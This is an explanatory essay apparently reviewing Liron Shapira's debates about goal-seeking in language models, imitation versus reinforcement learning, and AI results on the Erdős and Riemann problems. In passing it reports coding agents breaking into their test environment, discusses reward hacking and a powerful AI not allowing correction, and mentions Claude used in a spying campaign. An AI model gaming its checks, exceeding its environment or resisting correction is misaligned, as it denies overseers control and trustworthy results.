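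### Goal-completeness and intellidynamics

Part of Shapira's argument doesn't depend on the language models of any given year. In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2023, he defines a goal-complete AI as one "whose input is an arbitrary goal" and whose output is actions that effectively steer the future towards it. He models the term on Turing-completeness, the property of a machine that can run any program. Arcade games of the mid-1970s such as Breakout had circuits built for one game. Within decades, manufacturers were putting general-purpose chips into games, microwave ovens and toothbrushes, because all these devices process information and a general-purpose chip can do any kind of information processing.

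Shapira expects AI to go the same way, because so many human tools are clumsy ways of steering the future. He compares people who say that language models can only answer questions similar to something in their data to someone in 1976 saying "You can't play Doom inside Breakout!" That was true in 1976, so in the essay he largely accepts the complaint about the models of the time and disputes only what it implies about later ones. The same month, he conceded to Jaffee that prompts had to be fairly similar to something in the corpus.

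A commenter objected that the definition of goal-completeness is not rigorous. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible goal, including goals such as putting each atom in the universe at a specified random location. By that measure, choosing actions at random would do as well as a superintelligence. Shapira answered that most conceivable programs are just as pointless, and nobody thinks less of computers for it. This is a fair reply to the first point, since nobody wants randomly specified goals. But the commenter also pointed out that a machine that tries random actions forever will eventually stumble on any goal, so only the word "effectively" in the definition excludes such a machine. Unlike Turing-completeness, goal-completeness comes in degrees, and nobody has said how to measure them.

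A computer engineer objected on practical grounds that general-purpose chips won because they were cheap and reliable, and that engineers still choose the simplest chip that will do the job. If a general AI is hard to debug, companies might prefer a narrow one for important work. Shapira replied that he expects general systems to become at least as reliable as narrow ones, but this is a forecast about engineering that the analogy can't establish.

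By 2026 Shapira was calling this kind of reasoning "intellidynamics", the study of what any sufficiently advanced intelligence tends to do, however it works inside. The word echoes thermodynamics, which describes heat engines without reference to a particular design. His main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that money, resources and power help with almost any goal, so good plans for very different goals will contain similar steps. He contrasts intellidynamics with "psychoanalyzing" today's models, which he accuses Amodei of doing when Amodei describes their motivations as human-like.

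Shapira stresses that convergence is a fact about plans, not about particular AIs. The idea is therefore general, but someone has to examine language models to find out whether they select actions the way the theory assumes. Similarly, an engineer can use thermodynamics to calculate the most work a heat engine could do, but not to determine whether a particular object is a heat engine.

### Planning inside a predictor

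Rhyme is one place to look for goals in a language model, because a poet who wants to end a line on a particular word has to prepare for it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the first line of a couplet and let it write the second. They also recorded the model's internal activity at the end of first lines from different rhyme groups and calculated the average difference between two groups. Adding a multiple of that difference to the model's activity at a single position, usually the last word of the first line, was enough to change the rhyme at the end of the second line.

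Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, they removed the last word from second lines the models had written and hid the first lines. The models filled the gap with a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance, so the lines had been leading up to the rhyme. With ordinary questions, steering a model towards a different noun also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the noun.

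Maar and colleagues found this in both base and instruction-tuned models, though it was stronger in the larger models and after instruction tuning. So training on prediction alone can produce modest planning. Human writers plan their sentences, and a model that works out where a sentence is heading will predict it better. However, the model is planning for a word less than a line away, and it prepares for a word like "light" because the couplet calls for it, not because it cares about light.

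An older result showed how prediction training can also fail to teach planning. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan gave small models a map with several paths leading out from a starting point, and asked for the route to the end of one of them. The models did no better than picking a path at random. In ordinary training, a model is shown the correct route so far at every step, so it can get nearly every token right by looking up which point comes next. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and once the models had learned the shortcut, they had too little training signal left to learn that step. But models learned the task easily when they had to write the route backwards, and some succeeded when they had to predict the whole route without seeing the earlier steps. The failure came from how the training presented the answers, and writing one token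 at a time doesn't rule out planning.

A model that can plan also may not make full use of that ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) used small subtasks to estimate the abilities of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then tested whether the models fully used those abilities in a longer task. Most did not, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. This is evidence that the models of early 2025 were not relentless optimisers, but it is little evidence about whether newer models, which have had more training on long tasks, also underuse their abilities.

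### Imitation or reinforcement?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that competent behaviour in brains comes entirely from reinforcement learning, while in today's language models it comes largely from imitation. He calls imitative learning "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A language model that has learned to expect a certain word will produce that word when asked to write. People don't automatically produce what they expect in this way, so someone who has learned to expect thunder after lightning doesn't make the sound of thunder.

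Byrnes is nevertheless alarmed about AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says he is concerned about a future "brain-like" system that learns to predict the results of its actions and choose the actions that bring reward. He calls language models "profoundly different". When he returned to Doom Debates in early 2026, he told Shapira that he was working much less on language models than most people in AI safety. So a person can share Shapira's fear of goal-seeking machines and still think that critics of language models are right to stress imitation.

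The two kinds of training look surprisingly similar on paper. In a simple form, each adjusts the model to increase one of these quantities:

Prediction: log p(x), where x is text that people wrote

Reinforcement: R(y) × log p(y), where y is text that the model wrote and R(y) is its score

Pope had this resemblance in mind when he told Shapira that a game-playing program trained against itself "is imitating its past successes". He is right about the arithmetic, but the score R determines which attempts the model will imitate, even if no human has ever tried anything similar. Reinforcement therefore pulls a model towards whatever worked, rather than towards what people write, as prediction does. Stewart gave the example of models that ran into a bug while their coding task was loading and then fixed it or broke into the test environment, though nobody had set out to teach them to do either.

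Imitation can account for some goal-seeking, because people pursue goals in much of what they write, and AI companies pay experts to write more of it. A model can continue such text in the same goal-directed way. Reinforcement adds pressure to reach the goal even where imitation alone would have led the model to drift or stop. If that pressure explains most of the persistence of today's agents, then Shapira is right that these systems pursue goals, but mainly because of reinforcement rather than next-token prediction or the example of evolution. Jaffee's suggestion would fail because kind text is no longer the only thing shaping the model, which is a simpler reason than level skipping.

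Shapira came close to this argument earlier in the Jaffee interview, when he compared an advanced AI to a clever student with a stupid teacher. The student works out what passes the test and does that, whatever the teacher meant to teach. This worry is about reward, so it applies to any system trained by reinforcement, including one that began as a text predictor. Pope answered a similar point in their debate by noting that the part of the brain that produces rewards is much simpler than the part that learns, yet people still end up with recognisably human values. Shapira replied that the brain's reward system usually gets another chance to correct a mistake, but that a powerful enough AI might not allow one.

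## Can a model go beyond its training data?

Quintin Pope expected a model's abilities to follow the shape of its data but thought they could still become very great. Other people Shapira has answered see a firmer limit. They say a language model copes with situations like those in its training text but breaks down in new ones, so it can't replace people who regularly face new situations in their work.

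### Casado's heavy tail

Martin Casado's forecast depends on how often new situations arise. In the interview that Shapira answered in 2024, Casado said the universe is "heavy-tailed", meaning that something picked from it at random is probably rare. As an example, he said that perhaps 90% of Google searches are for common things, but if you count each distinct query only once, most are unusual.

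A system can handle most of the requests it receives but only a minority of the distinct ones. Suppose people make 100 searches, of which 90 are for five popular phrases and ten are each for something only one person wants. A system that knows only the popular phrases handles 90% of the traffic but just five of the fifteen distinct requests. Casado thinks language models are like this because their answers follow the distribution of their training data. In his view, they look impressive on everyday requests but do worse on a new job, because it consists mostly of exceptions.

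He pointed to self-driving cars. When he was starting his doctorate at Stanford, a driverless vehicle won a famous US government race and people declared the problem solved. Twenty years and nearly $100 billion later, he said, the economics of robotaxis were still three times worse than Uber's.

Shapira thought this was a strange thing to measure, since the driver accounts for about 60% of the cost of a ride and a car that really drives itself would save most of that. But he accepted much of the argument. A self-driving car may meet a truck loaded with traffic lights, a street celebration with its own rules, or another driver who gets out to argue. Nobody could list all such cases in advance, so Shapira thinks a car can't handle them all without general intelligence. He and Casado therefore roughly agree about why the last few per cent is so hard. But Shapira argues that people handle these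 rare cases with brains only modestly different from those of apes, so he expects machines to handle them after a few more design changes.

### How similar is "similar"?

Shapira also attacked the idea of a "new" situation. Almost any two-sentence prompt is one nobody has typed before, and ChatGPT usually copes. Casado would presumably say the prompt is still close to others in the data, but Shapira asked how Casado was measuring closeness. He granted that when ChatGPT suggested calling his podcast "Machine Mayhem Meditations", it had probably drawn on text about marketing and naming. But a critic can always find earlier text that feels similar enough. Unless the critic sets a threshold for similarity beforehand, no success by the model can count against the theory.

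This is a good objection, and Shapira uses it against nearly everyone in this part of the dispute. He adds that models seem to get further beyond their training data with each release. He doubted that GPT-2 could have named his podcast, thought GPT-3 probably could, and expected GPT-5 to solve much harder problems.

Shapira has two other regular replies, both weaker. He asks what AI can't do, since critics used to have easy answers, such as holding a conversation or drawing a picture from a description. But a limit can exist before anyone can describe it, and Casado did offer an example, the job of a general knowledge worker. Shapira also says that the people who now explain these abilities away did not foresee them. That is probably fair, but he couldn't say how far the next model would get either, admitting "I don't claim to know."

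Shapira also conceded that developers might build a model 1,000 times bigger than GPT-4 and find that it still has trouble with edge cases. "That is very plausible to me," he said. He thought the models of 2024 mainly lacked the ability to notice a mistake in a first attempt and try again, and to keep a long chain of logic together. This was a good diagnosis, because reasoning models, which became standard over the next year or so, write out long chains of working and often correct themselves on the way.

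### Retrieval or reasoning?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a more technical version of the objection. Shapira (2024), in *Liron Reacts to Subbarao Kambhampati on Machine Learning Street Talk*, spent three hours on his view that language models can produce creative ideas but can't truly reason. Kambhampati regards them as n-gram models on steroids. An n-gram model predicts a word by counting:

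p(next word | last n − 1 words) = (times those words came before that next word) / (times those words appeared at all)

If the last few words never appeared together in the data, both counts are zero and the formula gives no answer. A bigger table doesn't help much, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, and most never occur. A language model has to treat some contexts as similar to others, so the phrase "on steroids" stands in for most of what needs explaining. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval.

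One example in the episode is the old job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. A standard answer is that a round cover can't fall through its own hole. The first candidates had to work that out, but later ones could have read it in a book of interview questions, so a correct answer doesn't show the interviewer whether they reasoned or remembered. Kambhampati thinks a language model is like a candidate who has read every such book.

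The Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, makes a better test because the tester can change that number. With a shift of two, "cat" becomes "ecv". Internet forums have long used a shift of thirteen to hide spoilers and punchlines. Someone who understands the rule can undo any shift, but models of the GPT-4 generation were far better at thirteen than at less common shifts. Either they hadn't learned the general rule or they couldn't apply it reliably.

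Later models did better on such tests. In September 2024 Kambhampati's group gave block-stacking puzzles to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of those with the same logic but misleading names for the actions. Earlier models had scored close to zero on the renamed puzzles. The lower score on renamed puzzles supports Kambhampati's view, since new names shouldn't affect a model that reasons, but retrieval can't easily explain the improvement over earlier models. Kambhampati has since credited such gains largely to training and search that check the answers, and he warns against treating the steps a model writes out as a record of how it reasoned.

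### Innovation, initiative and taste

By 2026 some critics had moved the limit. Shapira's guest in *AI Took His Job, But He's Trying to Stay Optimistic*, a laid-off software architect known as Asian Dad Energy, thought an AI from a hundred years in the future could beat a company of 100 people in any established line of business. If the business depended on something truly new, he would still bet on the people. Kambhampati had accepted that models could be creative but denied that they could reason, whereas this guest denied them real creativity. This disagreement gives some support to Shapira's complaint that people draw the limit after the fact.

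Asian Dad Energy distinguished genuine innovation from derivative innovation, which recombines what is already known. He thought he had achieved genuine innovation about twice, in two software patents. Shapira proposed a blind test in which a reviewer from ten years ago would see one of those patents and the AI disproof of a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with no names attached. He asked whether the reviewer would pick the patent as the more original. Asian Dad Energy said no, because an outsider could hardly tell genuine innovation from derivative innovation, and even the inventor might struggle.

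That answer was candid, but it makes the distinction much less significant. The guest went on to say that AI innovation is "bounded by a ceiling, which is its training data", and that AI might find things under this ceiling that humanity has never found. Shapira replied that logic has a similar ceiling. A mathematician may use only a fixed set of rules, yet a long enough chain of permitted steps can lead to a result nobody has reached before. The guest answered that language models don't follow such chains and only parrot words from research papers. He was describing the mechanism again, without naming a result that it would rule out.

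The guest also argued that language models lack initiative. A person floating in a dark, silent tank keeps thinking, but a language model does nothing without a prompt, so someone always has to supply the first instruction. Shapira pointed out that the instruction could be "Make me the dictator", after which a program could run the model in a loop. The guest didn't find this far-fetched. He may be right that initiative comes from people, but that doesn't reassure him, since he agreed there was at least a 20% chance that by 2050 someone would use AI to destroy everyone.

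In *Even 0.1% P(Doom) Is Unacceptable*, Casey Muratori, a veteran game programmer, thought that within a century AI might manage any task where people already know what result they want. He was much less sure it could discover a new kind of thing that people will like. He asked how a machine could have known, before rock and roll existed, that people would enjoy a kick drum on one and a snare on three. In his view, a program can generate endless drum patterns, but a human still has to listen and choose. Even AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess superbly, started with rules that people had invented.

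Shapira suggested that a future AI could scan brains, run focus groups and end up with better taste than a top record producer. When Muratori said he meant an AI that starts from nothing, Shapira replied that an untrained model isn't a language model, which makes the point trivial. He was right, and the inventors of rock and roll didn't start from nothing either, since they had grown up with the blues. But Muratori's question about who does the listening is a good one, and Shapira's answer relies on technology that doesn't exist yet. Muratori thought the question had little bearing on doom, because AI could be lethal long before it could invent a genre.

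### An AI disproves Erdős

In mathematics it is much easier to check whether a new idea works. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane.

In *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*, a livestream from that month, Shapira worked through the small cases. Five points allow seven such pairs, and nine points allow eighteen. For large numbers Erdős used a grid. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four partners, which gives about 2n pairs. If you shrink the spacing to 1/√5, a point one step across and two steps up is exactly one unit away, because 1² + 2² = 5. Each point now has eight partners, and there are about 4n pairs. Finer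 grids do better still, and Erdős reached

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a positive constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could stop it from doing so. The model proved him wrong. It found ever larger arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. In a simplified version of the proof by human mathematicians, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That is absurdly small, but it doesn't shrink.

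According to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), an internal OpenAI model generated the mathematics of the proof in one shot, and people then improved the write-up with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model replaced the simple number system that corresponds to Erdős's grid with a series of ever more complicated ones. "Number fields deserve a closer look," it wrote in its working. Much of the mathematics was already in the literature, including the infinite towers of number systems that the proof needs. The new step was to let the systems grow without limit and apply them to this problem.

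Commentators disagree about whether that result goes beyond the training data. Aschieri, in *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence*, thinks the model combined brute force with enormous breadth of knowledge. He quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who saw it quickly try a wide range of ideas and then follow the crucial one methodically. Shankar himself drew a different conclusion, and Physics World reported him saying that such models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* calls AI's results of this kind "relatively low-hanging fruit" because none required an extensive new theory, but it counts spotting an unexpected connection as creative.

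Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who co-wrote the *Remarks*, suggests making the question less vague by asking how many hints an expert would need to rebuild a proof. For this proof, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", and the second might be to generalise the best known construction. He suspects the full list would be fairly short, and that another celebrated result about distances between points, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need a longer one. Counting hints gives the critics a rough measure of how far a proof is from existing knowledge, which Shapira keeps asking them for. Gowers also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could explain away like this.

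Shapira describes David Deutsch, the physicist who pioneered quantum computing, as holding that AI creates no new knowledge. A sympathiser explains the reasoning in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*: people invent explanations that were not in any past data, whereas language models remix what they were given. After the Erdős result, Shapira challenged Deutsch on X to a round of "Is It New Knowledge?" Deutsch had commented "Amazing" on the news, but he had not replied to Shapira by the 22 May livestream, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*.

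The model produced a true statement that nobody had known, and most experts had believed the opposite. If knowledge means explanation, it is less clear that the model produced any. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about the subject and answered "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than they had suspected. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Bloom and others soon used similar techniques on another of Erdős's open problems. A proof that only remixed existing work would be unlikely to help with another open problem, unless most human mathematics is also remixing.

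### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, which would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are spread out. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at it that summer. Claude failed, but it built on earlier human work to raise the share of zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

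Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). It would fill more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Unlike the Erdős disproof, this was a joint effort. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

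TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) described the proof as unreadable to humans. That makes it hard to apply Gowers's measure, because a long proof may contain many new ideas, or only a few and a lot of calculation. But the AI could not have retrieved the proof, because it did not exist beforehand.

### Which limit fell?

Together the two results refute the claim that systems built on language models can only return what is in their training data, or something trivially close to it. They also make it very hard to maintain that these systems can't complete a long argument correctly. Bloom says the model's Erdős proof was completely valid before any human improved it.

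These mathematical results don't show that predicting text is enough, because the models that produced them were not base models. Developers now also train their leading models with reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics because a checker can mark an answer right or wrong. In May, Gary Marcus asked whether the Erdős result came from a pure language model or from one working with tools such as Lean. A mathematician also guided part of the work on the Riemann proof. To find out what text prediction contributes alone, someone would have to give a base model the same problems and the same amount of time.

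Casado's claim about the economy also partly holds. A famous proof shows the best a system can do, but an employer wants to know how often it fails at routine work. The same model can be extraordinary at number theory and still mishandle one customer complaint in twenty. A proof also doesn't answer Muratori's doubt about taste, because it can be correct without pleasing anyone.

### Shapira's own forecasts

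Shapira republished the Casado episode in 2026 and said his claims had been ageing well. His main claim, that models would keep moving further from their data, has aged well. He had also said that self-driving that "actually works" was probably a couple of years away. By this he meant cars that drive better than people and can go many hundreds of miles without human help.

His warnings on other topics have a mixed record. He was warning about AI hacking in April 2023, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. But he admits that a forecast he made about unemployment was wrong. Casado could reasonably take that failed forecast as support for his own view, since employers can't replace a worker with a system that does only most of the job.

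Shapira can also overstate a trend. He told Asian Dad Energy that he was typing about three prompts an hour and that, extrapolating from the work of the evaluation group METR, he would be typing one every three hours in two months. Going from twenty minutes of independent work to three hours is a ninefold increase, or slightly more than three doublings. METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), so the change should take most of a year.

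Muratori refuses to make such forecasts. Programmers have a saying, he told Shapira, that "interpolation works and extrapolation doesn't", and he thinks only people working on the leading models have much chance of guessing what comes next. The saying applies equally to Casado's expectation that the next few years of AI would resemble the previous eighty. In the Asian Dad Energy episode, Shapira put his own estimate of the chance of doom at roughly 50% by 2050, give or take 30 points, though elsewhere he has said 50% by 2040. He is honest about how little he knows in giving a range of 20% to 80%, but almost nothing that happens before 2050 could show that range to be wrong.
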